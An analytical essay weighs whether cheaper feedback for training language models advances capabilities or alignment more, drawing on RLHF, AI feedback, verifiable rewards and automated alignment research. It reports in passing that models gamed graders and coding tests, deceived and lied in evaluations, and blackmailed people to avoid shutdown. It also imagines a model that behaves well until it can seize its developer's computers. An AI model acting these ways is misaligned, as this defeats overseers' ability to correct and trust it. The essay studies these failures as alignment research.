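# Cheaper Feedback for Training AI: Does It Speed Up Capabilities or Alignment, and Who Gains?

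## What feedback is, how it trains a model, and what it means for it to get cheaper

In AI training, feedback is any judgement of a model's output that developers use to change the model. It matters most for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Developers build these models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Post-training is everything after that. It is meant to make the model useful, skilled and well behaved, and much of it uses feedback.

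In 2022 most of that feedback came from paid people. Other language models, test suites and simulated offices now supply a large part of it at a small fraction of the price. This change could mostly help developers build more powerful models, or mostly help them build models that behave as intended. It also shifts income from the firms and workers who sell human judgements to those who sell the replacements.

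### One prompt through post-training

A freshly pretrained model tends to continue a question rather than answer it. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert prompts the pretrained version of Llama 3.1, a large model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output begins with George W. Bush and continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the Gregorian calendar, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3, a post-trained model on the same base, gives only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

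The standard route from one to the other comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Contractors first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the model trained to imitate them. This taught it the format of question and answer before the judging started.

Suppose a user writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. The model gives two answers. One tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other calls the panic a normal reaction and suggests a single practice run. A judge marks the second, warmer answer as better, and the two answers and the mark form a preference pair. Much of the method's appeal is that the judge doesn't have to write an answer. As Lambert points out, telling a good answer from a bad one is far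 easier than producing a good one.

Having a person mark every answer a model produces during training would cost too much, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's preferences. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The reward model learned from these pairs to give any answer a single score. The difference between two answers' scores represents the log odds that a person would prefer one to the other. If one answer scores one point above another, the reward model predicts a 73 per cent chance that a labeller will prefer it. The contractors were screened and trained, but they agreed with one another only 72.6 per cent of the time, so the signal is noisy.

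Reinforcement learning does the rest. The model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Leaving out refinements, training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

Here r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and π₀ is the probability before this step began. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting point, and β sets its strength. Developers need the penalty because the reward model only approximates the judgement of the people it stands in for. If training optimises the score far enough, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse.

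### How the judge changed

That loop is still recognisable in today's systems. What has changed most is who or what does the judging.

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used human labels for helpfulness but replaced those for harmfulness with a model's judgements, guided by about ten principles written in ordinary English. A model first criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers using a randomly drawn principle, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the rewrites. Next, a model compared pairs of answers to harmful prompts and used a principle to pick the better one. The researchers trained the reward model on these choices and on human judgements of helpfulness. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained with human harm labels. Bai and colleagues' main aim was not to save money but to develop supervision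 that could keep up with more capable models, and to be able to change the objective without collecting new labels each time.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared human and AI judges directly, which the earlier experiment did not. The researchers ran the loop once with human preferences and once with preferences from Google's PaLM 2. The AI judge tended to favour an answer for its position, so they gave it each pair in both orders. Human evaluators preferred the AI-feedback model's summaries to a baseline's 71 per cent of the time, against 73 per cent for the human-feedback model, a difference too small to be meaningful. AI feedback did better on harmlessness, with 88 per cent of answers harmless against 76 per cent for human feedback. These tasks were fairly easy, though, and parity on summaries of Reddit posts proves little about harder ones. Lambert's rule of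 thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, and AI preference data is the reverse. Buying more labels averages out noise but does not remove a bias they all share.

Some tasks can be graded without anyone judging quality. A mathematics answer can be checked against the correct one, and a program can be run against tests. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, gave training on such checks its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They used it for mathematics and for instructions precise enough for a program to check.

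The Chinese company DeepSeek then showed how much the method could improve a model. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a model rewarded only for correct answers and the right format. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the algorithm compared each answer's score with the group's average. Suppose four of the 16 are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0. The average is 0.25. The algorithm subtracts this from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the comparison gives the model nothing to learn from. Over the run, accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

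DeepSeek used answer keys instead of learned reward models for reasoning tasks, because it had seen models exploit reward models in large training runs. It brought reward models back for everyday questions when it built the finished product, R1. One was trained for helpfulness on 66,000 preference pairs, which DeepSeek selected from the judgements of one of its earlier models. A separate safety model was trained on 106,000 prompts with answers marked safe or unsafe.

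Most work that people want done has no answer key, but rubrics can partly supply one. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request that a museum curator suggest five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. It has ten items, some strict (there must be exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period) and some softer (the language should be engaging). Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model use a reference answer to write 7 to 20 weighted items for each prompt. In the simplest version, the reward is the weight of the items an answer satisfies divided by the total weight, which makes a verifiable reward the special case of a rubric with one item.

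They did better still by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall mark. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded against doctors' criteria, a small model scored 35.9 per cent after this training, compared with 31.7 when the judge had the reference answer but no rubric. Human-written rubrics did no better, at 34.8. But when the rubric-writing model had no reference answers to work from, the score fell to 32.0, so most of the gain depended on someone supplying a good answer beforehand. Rubrics are also useful where an answer key exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the method, describes rubrics that penalise bad reasoning behind a correct final answer, which a right-or-wrong check would miss.

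The newest source of feedback is the RL environment, a simulated setting in which a model can act. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in and around this industry for the research group Epoch AI, give the example of a copy of Airbnb's website where the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a given city for given dates. An automatic grader checks the answer. Other environments imitate spreadsheets, financial terminals or a software team's code. Mathematics and coding came first, and office work is now a major area of growth. People still do much of the work, but earlier in the process. Someone who once judged individual answers may now write a task and its grader, which can then score any number of attempts. The interviewees' main worry about quality was that models find ways to game the graders.

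Developers also continue to use human judgement in training. Lambert reports that leading developers still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though academic studies find that synthetic preferences perform comparably.

### Two senses of "cheaper"

Feedback can get cheaper because each judgement costs less money. Lambert puts the price of a human preference judgement at a dollar or more in 2026, and an AI one at under a cent. Feedback can also get cheaper because each judgement carries more information, so a model needs fewer attempts to learn the same thing. For example, a teacher who writes "wrong" at the foot of a forty-line proof gives sparse feedback, while circling the mistake in line 12 would be dense feedback.

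The best-known test of the difference also shows that denser feedback can cost more. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to label about 800,000 individual steps in 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on final answers alone, then used each to pick the best of 100 attempts at recent exam questions. The step-level model's picks were right 72.9 per cent of the time, against 63.8 per cent for the other model's. The two training sets were not comparable, so they also ran a smaller controlled experiment, and step-level feedback gave better results there too. The step labels cost more because they needed people, whereas a program could check the final answers almost for free.

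It can also be less trustworthy. *VeriGate* (2026) explains that a reward for the final answer is hard to cheat when the checker is sound, but the models that grade individual steps are themselves trained and have biases that the model under training can exploit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes much the same trade-off.

Some recent training methods provide feedback that is both cheap and dense. In on-policy distillation, as Lambert describes it, the model in training writes an answer and a teacher model scores every token. The score is positive if the teacher was more likely than the model to write that token, and negative if it was less likely. A thousand-token answer therefore provides a thousand signals without needing a person. Several developers use the technique to merge specialist models into one; Lambert counts nine specialists behind Kimi K3, a Chinese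 model from July 2026. Cheaper feedback lowers labelling costs, while denser feedback mainly lowers computing costs, which are much larger.

### Capabilities and alignment

A model's capabilities are what it can do when it tries. Alignment is whether its behavior and goals match what its developers and users intend. A model can have either without the other. For example, it might answer advanced chemistry questions well but ignore the rules about what chemistry information to share.

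This distinction quickly blurs when a model is trained to follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues presented InstructGPT as alignment work. In their account, GPT-3 was misaligned because it had learned to predict web pages rather than to do what a user asks. After training on feedback, a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) produced answers that labellers preferred to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT models made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. The small model surely did not know more than a model over a hundred times its size. The feedback improved its alignment by getting it to use what it knew in the way the user wanted.

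A customer would see the same change, produced by the same preference pairs, as a gain in capability. A model that had been awkward to use would now summarise, rewrite and answer on request. It could even answer questions about code, which had hardly featured in the feedback. Lambert credits this kind of training with making ChatGPT's success possible.

The two goals can also conflict. InstructGPT did worse on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, until its developers adjusted the training and recovered most of the loss. Such a loss is called an "alignment tax", and it gives developers a reason to skip alignment work. Lightman and colleagues argue that their step-by-step feedback has a negative alignment tax, at least in mathematics, because it rewards reasoning that people can follow and endorse and also leads to more correct answers. Developers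 will adopt a method like that without persuasion, but it will also make their models more capable.

The words "aims at" raise a further difficulty. The kinds of feedback described above score what a model produces, so a model that behaves well because it has the intended goals can get the same score as one that behaves well because good behaviour earns high scores.

### What it means to change the pace

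If the same feedback can serve both capabilities and alignment, we need to know whether making it cheaper advances alignment relative to capabilities. Moving one line of research forward relative to another is called differential progress. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) asks safety researchers to improve the ratio of safety to capabilities, and warns that advancing general capabilities has mixed effects on safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) adds that safety progress is hard to measure, because many safety properties are so closely tied to general ability that a company can train a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety.

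The pace of capabilities work matters as well as the ratio of alignment progress to capabilities progress, as a made-up example shows. Suppose very powerful systems are eight years of capabilities work away, and making them safe will take ten years of alignment work, both at today's rates. The systems will arrive with the alignment work four-fifths done. If both rates double, the alignment work will still be four-fifths done when the systems arrive, but they will arrive in four years, leaving legislatures, courts and the public half as long to prepare. If cheaper feedback instead doubled the pace of capabilities work and tripled that of alignment work, the alignment work would finish eight months before the systems arrived, but they would still arrive four years early. Someone who cares mostly about the ratio would welcome this, but someone who thinks institutions need the time might not.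 The effects on pace and ratio therefore need to be judged separately, though they can be hard to separate in practice. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a mathematical model of how to divide computing power, includes a variant in which extra computing for safety also speeds up capabilities.

People hold three broad views on cheap feedback. The first is that it mainly speeds up capabilities, because the skills that are cheapest to score are the ones that make models more powerful. The second is that it mainly helps alignment, which has always depended on human judgement that was slow and expensive to collect. The third is that the price of feedback never held either field back, so a lower price changes less than people in the other two camps expect.

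## The case that cheap feedback mainly speeds up capabilities

People who hold this view rarely deny that cheap feedback helps alignment, but they think it helps capabilities more or uses up time that alignment needs. Most of their arguments come from a wider dispute over whether AI will speed up capabilities research before it speeds up alignment research. Those arguments apply here because cheap feedback, besides training models in particular skills, trains them to do AI research, which can then speed up everything else.

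### What a program can check

Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. Wei lists five properties that make a task good for training: everyone agrees on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and the check ranks answers instead of only passing or failing them. He predicts that any task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify will be solved by AI".

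Wei was not writing about alignment, but the same point applies to it. Suppose a developer wants a model to speed up slow database queries without changing their results. A program can time thousands of attempts at once and compare each one's results with the original's. If the developer instead wants the model to tell users the truth when a lie would please them, checking is harder. People disagree about whether a tactful omission counts as a lie, and the checker has to know the truth and, ideally, what the model believed. A judge who likes to be pleased will also rate the lie highly. The same budget therefore buys far more usable feedback on the database queries than on honesty.

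*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* extends the argument to AI research. It rates ten research areas from 1 to 10 on several factors, including how clearly researchers can tell success from failure. On that factor, the five capabilities areas average 7.5 and the five safety areas average 3.4. Training efficiency scores 9.1, and alignment theory scores 1.4. The paper forecasts that most capabilities research will become ten times faster before most safety research does.

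These ratings average one person's judgements with those of three chatbots, after about a week's work, so they are a neat summary of the view but weak evidence for it. They also don't all favour capabilities. In them, a shortage of computing power holds back capabilities research more than safety research, and when all the factors are combined, three safety areas rank above improvements to pretraining: interpretability, which studies what goes on inside a model; testing models for dangerous abilities; and AI control, which designs safeguards meant to hold even if a model tries to get round them.

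But Wei also argues that writing an answer key or a good set of tests makes a task easy to check from then on. The present imbalance therefore partly reflects where people have put that effort. Alignment researchers can write answer keys and tests too, and Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes AI agents that improved benchmark scores on all ten of the failures they worked on.

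A commenter on the tenfold forecast argues that once a model does well at most tasks that take a week, testing whether the next model is better also takes a very long time, while many safety tests stay short. Capabilities researchers would then need quick proxies of their own. They already have one for pretraining, the model's error in predicting text, and they don't need one for efficiency work, which holds the model's ability fixed. Elsewhere, their advantage could shrink because feedback on capabilities would get worse, without feedback on alignment getting any better.

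### Tests that nobody can safely run

In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues on the alignment team of the UK government's AI Security Institute, Charlie Griffin argues that researchers often have to trade off the directness of feedback against its safety. He compares this to drug research, where giving a drug to patients teaches researchers the most but could kill someone, while testing it on cells in a dish is safe but teaches them much less. He worries that alignment research, unlike capabilities research, may have no reasonable compromise between the two.

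Suppose a company wants to train an AI to make money. It could score the AI on a simulated trading account, on a real one, or on the market value of a company that the AI runs by any legal means. Each option measures the goal more directly than the one before and carries more financial and legal risk. But the risk rises gradually, and even a reckless company that went straight to the last option could probably survive several failures and learn from them.

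A developer choosing between two methods for making a model better at mathematics can train it both ways and compare the scores. Suppose the developer is instead choosing between two methods meant to stop a future model from seizing control of the developer's computers, and models trained by either method behave perfectly in every simulation. Those models might only be waiting until they have enough power to get away with behaving differently. The direct test is to give one of them that power and watch, but if the method has failed, there may be nobody able to try the other one.

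Griffin calls such tasks "unsafe to verify". One safe substitute is to train an AI to produce what "looks like good alignment research to human evaluators", but the resulting work may only look good. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that human judgement is systematically flawed on many of these tasks. For capabilities research, Griffin claims only that the feedback itself does no great damage. He doesn't claim that automating the research is safe, since the result might be a misaligned system.

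He names two disputed questions that the argument depends on: how much we can learn about superhuman models from experiments on today's, and whether progress between them will be gradual. One reader replied that progress so far has been fast but continuous, with small gaps between successive models. If that continues, the results of testing this year's model should mostly apply to next year's. This is a good reply where the danger grows with a model's skill, but it is weaker where the danger depends on opportunity, which can arrive suddenly. A company might give a model control of its training computers in a week when the model's skills barely change, and the model's earlier good behaviour would look the same whether it was trustworthy or waiting for such a chance.

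In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith suggests a way round the problem. He argues that much alignment research is ordinary science, in which people run experiments and check whether a hypothesis fits the data. Other parts are "conceptual", meaning that experiments and formal proofs don't help much in judging them, so people have to rely on thinking. He would automate the experimental part first and use the extra labour to build better ways of judging the rest, such as tools for seeing inside models and studies of how their behaviour on checkable tasks carries over to uncheckable ones. That could help a great deal without anyone running the catastrophic test, though someone would still have to decide when the indirect evidence is good enough.

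### Revenue as the final grader

Capabilities research also includes tasks that are hard to judge, such as scoring a document about company culture or saying in advance whether a research idea is promising. But as Griffin points out, the document eventually affects profit, and the idea eventually affects benchmark scores.

A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* extends this argument. Developers can ultimately judge progress in capabilities by objective measures (revenue now, and perhaps world production of chips and electricity later), but they can judge progress in alignment only by human judgement, which may be wrong. They can also recover from mistakes in capabilities research. If a faulty grader teaches a coding model to delete the tests it can't pass, customers complain about broken software and the developer repairs the grader. After a mistake about the alignment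 of a very powerful system, developers might not get a second attempt. The commenter concludes that capabilities research may be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment. Carlsmith replied that he thought this very possible.

Revenue is a poor training signal, however, because it arrives months late and compresses thousands of decisions into one figure. It is mainly useful for helping developers decide which of their cheap graders to trust. It also rewards some alignment, since customers don't want an agent that ignores instructions or lies about having finished a job. But it can't reward alignment that customers never see, so a model that behaves well only until it has a chance to misbehave brings in as much money as one that would never misbehave.

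Carlsmith raises a different objection. Someone who thinks alignment will fall behind has to show that it is harder to score than capabilities research and the other sciences that companies badly want to automate, not just that it is hard to score. Another commenter gave an example from biology, where he had found two very different published figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical messengers, about one millisecond and about ten. He argued that repeating the experiments would not have settled the matter, because one of them rested on a mistaken assumption about what it measured. Noticing that takes conceptual thinking, and drug companies will pay for AI that can do it, so they would fund part of what alignment research needs.

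Carlsmith accepts the point about market pressure but finds it only partly reassuring, because experiments can't settle the parts of alignment that resemble philosophy or forecasting, and because the improvements may come too late, after AI has already taken over much of capabilities research. The biology commenter also worries that when an AI reports no flaws in a paper, a person can't confirm that it missed nothing, though they can usually confirm a flaw it does point out.

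### Serial time

Aiming cheap feedback at the skills that alignment research most lacks could still speed up capabilities. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* warns that capabilities research largely lacks the same skills, such as messy conceptual reasoning and reliable work on problems without a known answer. When researchers found that asking a model to think step by step improved its answers, this looked like a harmless way to get better work out of existing models, but it led to today's reasoning models.

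A long reply to that essay argues that the spillover is small, because training on one kind of task usually doesn't carry over far to others, and because AI companies already work so hard on research skills that a few outsiders teaching models philosophy would add little. The essay answers part of this by arguing that if the philosophy training is easy and useful, and the skills overlap, it is hard to see why only the capabilities side should have no easy gains left. Experiments are needed to find out how far the skills overlap, and neither side has much evidence.

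Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, thinks that work which advances both alignment and capabilities usually does more harm than good, even if it advances alignment more. In *A note about differential technological development*, he asks readers to imagine that aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across most intellectual work, takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be done in parallel, in pieces of five years each. The other 100 fall into four pieces of 25 years each, which extra staff can't shorten because each step depends on the one before.

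Forty researchers could do all of this in 25 years, with four on the serial pieces and 36 on the rest. If AGI is 26 years away, they finish with a year to spare. If some advance completed all 900 person-years of parallel work but brought AGI two years closer, researchers would have done 996 of the 1,000 person-years when AGI arrived, and each of the four serial pieces would still need another year. In this example, Soares writes, "shortening overall timelines by 2 years is a death sentence". Cheap feedback looks like the kind of advance he has in mind, because it lets researchers run and score many more experiments at once. His clearest example of parallel work is observing how models behave. His example of serial work is finding the right concepts for thinking about minds, which he compares to developing general relativity.

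The numbers are invented, and Soares says his real picture is more complicated. Several readers doubted that alignment has such a long serial part. One noted that the examples came from mathematics and theory, while engineering speeds up enormously when a country puts more people on it, as in wartime. Another answered that engineers can work in parallel once somebody knows what to build, and that alignment hasn't reached that stage. A third hoped for a rougher kind of success, in which people learn to align each generation of systems just well enough to help align the next. This wouldn't require a complete theory, but alignment would have to stay ahead at every step.

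Soares's argument has two more serious difficulties. First, capabilities research may also have a serial part, in which case cheap feedback could speed up its parallel work without bringing AGI much closer. Second, the 25 years are years of human thought. An AI that thinks many times faster than a person could finish serial work in far less time, which is one reason Carlsmith wants to automate alignment research. Soares's arithmetic holds only if AI can't do the serial part, or if people can't trust the result when it does. People find conceptual work hardest to check, so much of the serial argument depends on whether anyone can solve Griffin's problem.

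### Would it have happened anyway?

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe from unaligned AGI above 10 per cent should regard speeding up public progress towards AGI as "obviously bad". It allows for exceptions, but only with an overwhelming argument, because money and prestige reward people for finding reasons to advance capabilities, and any group can act on such a reason without asking the others.

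The usual defence of such work is that somebody else would soon have done it, as Paul Christiano argued about research on training from human feedback. Conjecture replies that AI researchers don't find every good idea promptly. It also argues that early progress is roughly exponential, so a small gain now has large effects later.

If capabilities double every year, a one-off gain of 10 per cent brings every later milestone forward by about seven weeks, however distant the milestone is, even though the difference in ability keeps growing. If a rival would have found the same improvement six months later, even those seven weeks may disappear, unless the first group has used its lead to discover something else. Timing still matters, but one research group's contribution may be small. Conjecture argues that small contributions add up when every alignment researcher excuses their own.

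Conjecture also rejects the idea that researchers should bring out the hidden abilities of existing models early to avoid a sudden jump in capabilities later. A small circle around AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game, knew for a few years about prompting models to reason step by step. When the technique became widely known, developers began training models to do it. Conjecture regards the delay as time gained, and thinks finding a hidden ability is hard to distinguish from creating a new one.

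The defence that others would have done it anyway bears mostly on whether a particular researcher is to blame. If anything, it supports the claim that cheap feedback speeds up capabilities, because it depends on developers adopting whatever works. Their leaders have said something similar. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduces a 2026 statement whose signatories include the heads of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. The signatories warn that capabilities may outrun people's ability to understand or control AI, that society may need "the option to buy time", and that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. The commenter who proposed revenue as the final grader looks to laws and shared norms to slow capabilities research, because the least worried developers will otherwise set the pace.

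## The case that cheap feedback mainly helps alignment

Capabilities researchers could already measure much of their progress automatically, while researchers who wanted a model to be honest or considerate had to pay people to read its answers. On this view, cheaper feedback helps alignment more because alignment research relied more on paid human judgement. Supporters of this view can accept that capabilities gain too, as long as alignment gains more.

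### What human feedback taught

The effects of one earlier fall in the cost of feedback can now be assessed. Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers Paul Christiano spoke to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. Christiano, who worked at OpenAI until early 2021, helped show that it was practical, which led to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind InstructGPT. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he defends that work against the charge that it did more harm than good.

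His main argument is that alignment researchers couldn't get far with the harder problems until somebody had solved this one. He expected RLHF to run into trouble on tasks that people can't judge well, but few researchers wanted to repair a method that nobody had made work. The proposed repairs also build on RLHF. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person picks the winner. In recursive reward modelling, people use AI assistants to help them judge work they couldn't judge alone. Both methods train a model on expensive judgements, so cheaper judgements let researchers try more versions.

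Christiano guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by only a few tenths of a per cent between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He argues that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed RLHF by the time it mattered commercially.

One commenter found this hard to believe just after the success of ChatGPT, which he thought differed from GPT-3 mainly in its use of RLHF. He estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities. Christiano gave more credit to the easy chat interface and to the public not knowing how good models already were. Their views moved closer during the exchange. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have added 2 to 5 per cent to total AI investment. He estimated that its release had brought advanced AI forward by one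 to four weeks, while the commenter estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

The commenter later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was aggressive towards users and which he believed Microsoft had trained without RLHF. This suggested to him that RLHF made the difference between a product a company could sell and one it couldn't. Another reader replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF didn't. Both were guessing about how Microsoft had trained it. In any case, the estimates in weeks cover only how much RLHF sped up capabilities. To judge the ratio of alignment to capabilities, we would also need to estimate how much it sped up alignment research, which is harder.

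Christiano concedes more about the benefits. Most of the research he hoped RLHF would lead to didn't work well on GPT-3. Debate needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected to give interesting results. Researchers could therefore have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and meanwhile studied methods better suited to small models. He finds this the most compelling argument against the work's impact, though it matters less now that researchers have much larger models. He also says that improving RLHF doesn't automatically count as alignment progress, and that if training on human evaluations can't work for powerful systems, most of the benefits he claims aren't real.

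### The alignment tax

Developers are more likely to do alignment work if it costs them little, and in 2022 it did. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day of computing at a million billion operations per second. Ouyang and colleagues used 4.9 to teach the model to imitate their contractors' answers and 60 for the reinforcement learning version, together less than 2 per cent of the original amount. They presented RLHF as a method with a low alignment tax.

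OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) adds that so little training can teach a model little that is new, and mostly "unlocks" abilities it already has. This supports the view that feedback mainly served alignment at the time, although abilities that users couldn't reach before are worth a lot to a company selling the model.

Cheaper judgements don't reduce every part of the alignment tax. InstructGPT got worse at reading comprehension and translation, and its developers reduced those losses by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning. That was a change to the algorithm, and buying more labels might not have helped.

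The 2022 figures are also a poor guide to what alignment costs today. Reinforcement learning has grown enormously, and much of it now teaches mathematics, coding and office work, so the size of post-training is no longer a good measure of spending on alignment. Reinforcement learning can also cause misalignment. Jan Leike, who worked on InstructGPT and later moved to Anthropic, recalls in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that early models with a lot of this training behaved worryingly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tests, OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations, and its successor o3 lied a lot. Part of the alignment tax is now the work of correcting misalignment caused by training for skills.

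Leike thinks these repairs can be cheap. In tests where they acted on their own, several models would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. To fix this, Anthropic's researchers made some example answers and training prompts, along with synthetic data for the reward model. Starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, this kind of misbehaviour fell to almost nothing, so developers have little excuse for skipping a fix like that.

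But cheap feedback can push a model in any direction. Leike notes that it would be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude that is just as capable. The repair also dealt with behaviour that people could recognise by reading it. Leike calls this alignment "on easy mode" and expects current methods to work less well once people can't follow what models are doing.

### Alignment that pays for itself

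Developers need even less persuading if alignment training improves the product. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay written soon after OpenAI released o1, argues that some alignment training does this. Its main example is RLHF, which all the leading companies adopted because it made their models more useful, whether or not they cared much about alignment. The essay also quotes Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (2022), which found that alignment training reduced the abilities of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters but improved those of larger ones. If that pattern holds, the alignment tax should fall as models grow.

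The authors also surveyed more than a hundred alignment researchers with grant funding. About 70 per cent disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also advance capabilities, and about 65 per cent disagreed that the two goals are mutually exclusive. Respondents overestimated their colleagues' hostility to capabilities work. The survey is useful evidence about attitudes in the field, but it doesn't show that the alignment tax is negative. Someone can think that alignment and capabilities are compatible and still expect capabilities to gain more from the same research.

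The essay's strongest recent evidence is o1's reported fourfold improvement on a hard test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. But Leike reports high rates of deception in the same model. A model can improve on one part of alignment while doing badly on another, and a company has more reason to fix the part its customers notice. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports more broadly that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, but finds the improvement too small to match the higher stakes.

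One reader of the essay argued that judges in RLHF reward both helpfulness and harmlessness, and that the model would probably become even more capable if they rewarded only helpfulness. On this view, rewarding harmlessness reduces capability. The authors replied that the gain in capabilities is integral to how RLHF works. They are right about the technique as a whole, but a developer can still choose how much weight to give helpfulness and harmlessness.

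Another reader objected that the tax should include what else the money could have bought. Suppose a developer would gain 2 per cent more customers by spending $1 million on honesty training, but 5 per cent more by spending it on coding tasks. The honesty training has a negative tax compared with doing nothing, but a positive tax of 3 percentage points compared with the coding tasks. If feedback becomes ten times cheaper, the developer can buy much more of both, but coding may still attract more customers for the same money.

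The hardest objection to this view is that capability teams can use the same cheap judges and have larger budgets. Alignment gains relative to capabilities only if cheap judgements help alignment more, or if extra coding tasks stop improving capabilities sooner than extra honesty training stops improving alignment.

A third reader pointed out that alignment research might make AI more useful on average even if the easiest way to build a very powerful AI is still dangerous. The authors accepted this point. They hope for techniques that improve both safety and capabilities so much that a company would fall behind without them.

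### Turning computing power into researchers

Leike and his colleagues at Anthropic think alignment research lacks people more than anything else. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a slow loop in which a person proposes a fix, runs the experiment, and checks that the fix works elsewhere without making the model less capable. If AI agents can do this work, a company can buy computing power instead of searching for more experts in a small field. Cheap feedback makes this possible because the agents need a score for every idea they try.

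In 2023, Leike and Ilya Sutskever started a team at OpenAI that aimed to solve alignment for superintelligent AI within four years. According to the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team planned to build a trustworthy, human-level AI alignment researcher first, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. By January 2026, according to *Alignment is not solved*, Claude was writing almost all of the research code and reading most of the transcripts. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25 per cent of their staff to keep their AI assistants. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), an hour of an agent's research cost $22.

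Capability teams can use these agents too, so the argument works only if alignment research has a greater shortage of people than capabilities research. Suppose an alignment team has 20 researchers and enough computing power for 100, while a capabilities team has 500 researchers and enough for 600. If both add as many agents as their computing power allows, the alignment team's output rises fivefold and the capabilities team's rises by a fifth. Alignment research goes from a twenty-fifth of capabilities research to a sixth. After that, both teams are short of computing power, and the company decides how to divide any new chips. Cheap research labour could therefore give alignment a large one-time gain, with no more to follow unless the company also gives the alignment team more computing power.

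The gain also depends on how much of the work agents can do. If they do 90 per cent of it instantly and people do the other 10 per cent at the old speed, research goes at most ten times faster. Leike says decisions based on research taste, a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, take up only a small part of his team's time. Where models lack taste, he suggests letting them try many ideas and repeating those with interesting results many times. Anthropic expects that the main bottleneck could then become evaluating whether people can be confident in the results.

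A commenter on Leike's essay doubts that repetition would provide that confidence. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, but copies of one model tend to make the same ones. More repetitions wouldn't remove these shared mistakes, just as more AI labels wouldn't remove a bias the labels share. The copies' judgement also affects every stage of the work, including what to plot and which patterns to report, so people can't check it all separately.

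Research on debate has been slow even with help from automation. In notes from 2026, David Demitri Africa cites Google DeepMind's work on debate, where a very strong team ran into problems that were hard to foresee. For example, the team's AI juries gave judgements that were too similar, and the team lacked good benchmarks. A debate also runs over many turns and ends in a sparse, unreliable score, so adding agents helps less than it would on a problem with a quick, accurate test.

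### Beginning with what experiments can settle

Carlsmith takes this difference into account by planning to automate experimental research before conceptual research. His goal is AI that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He calls this an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). People would need to align this AI researcher, which they could continue to supervise, and it could then help them work out how to align a superintelligence.

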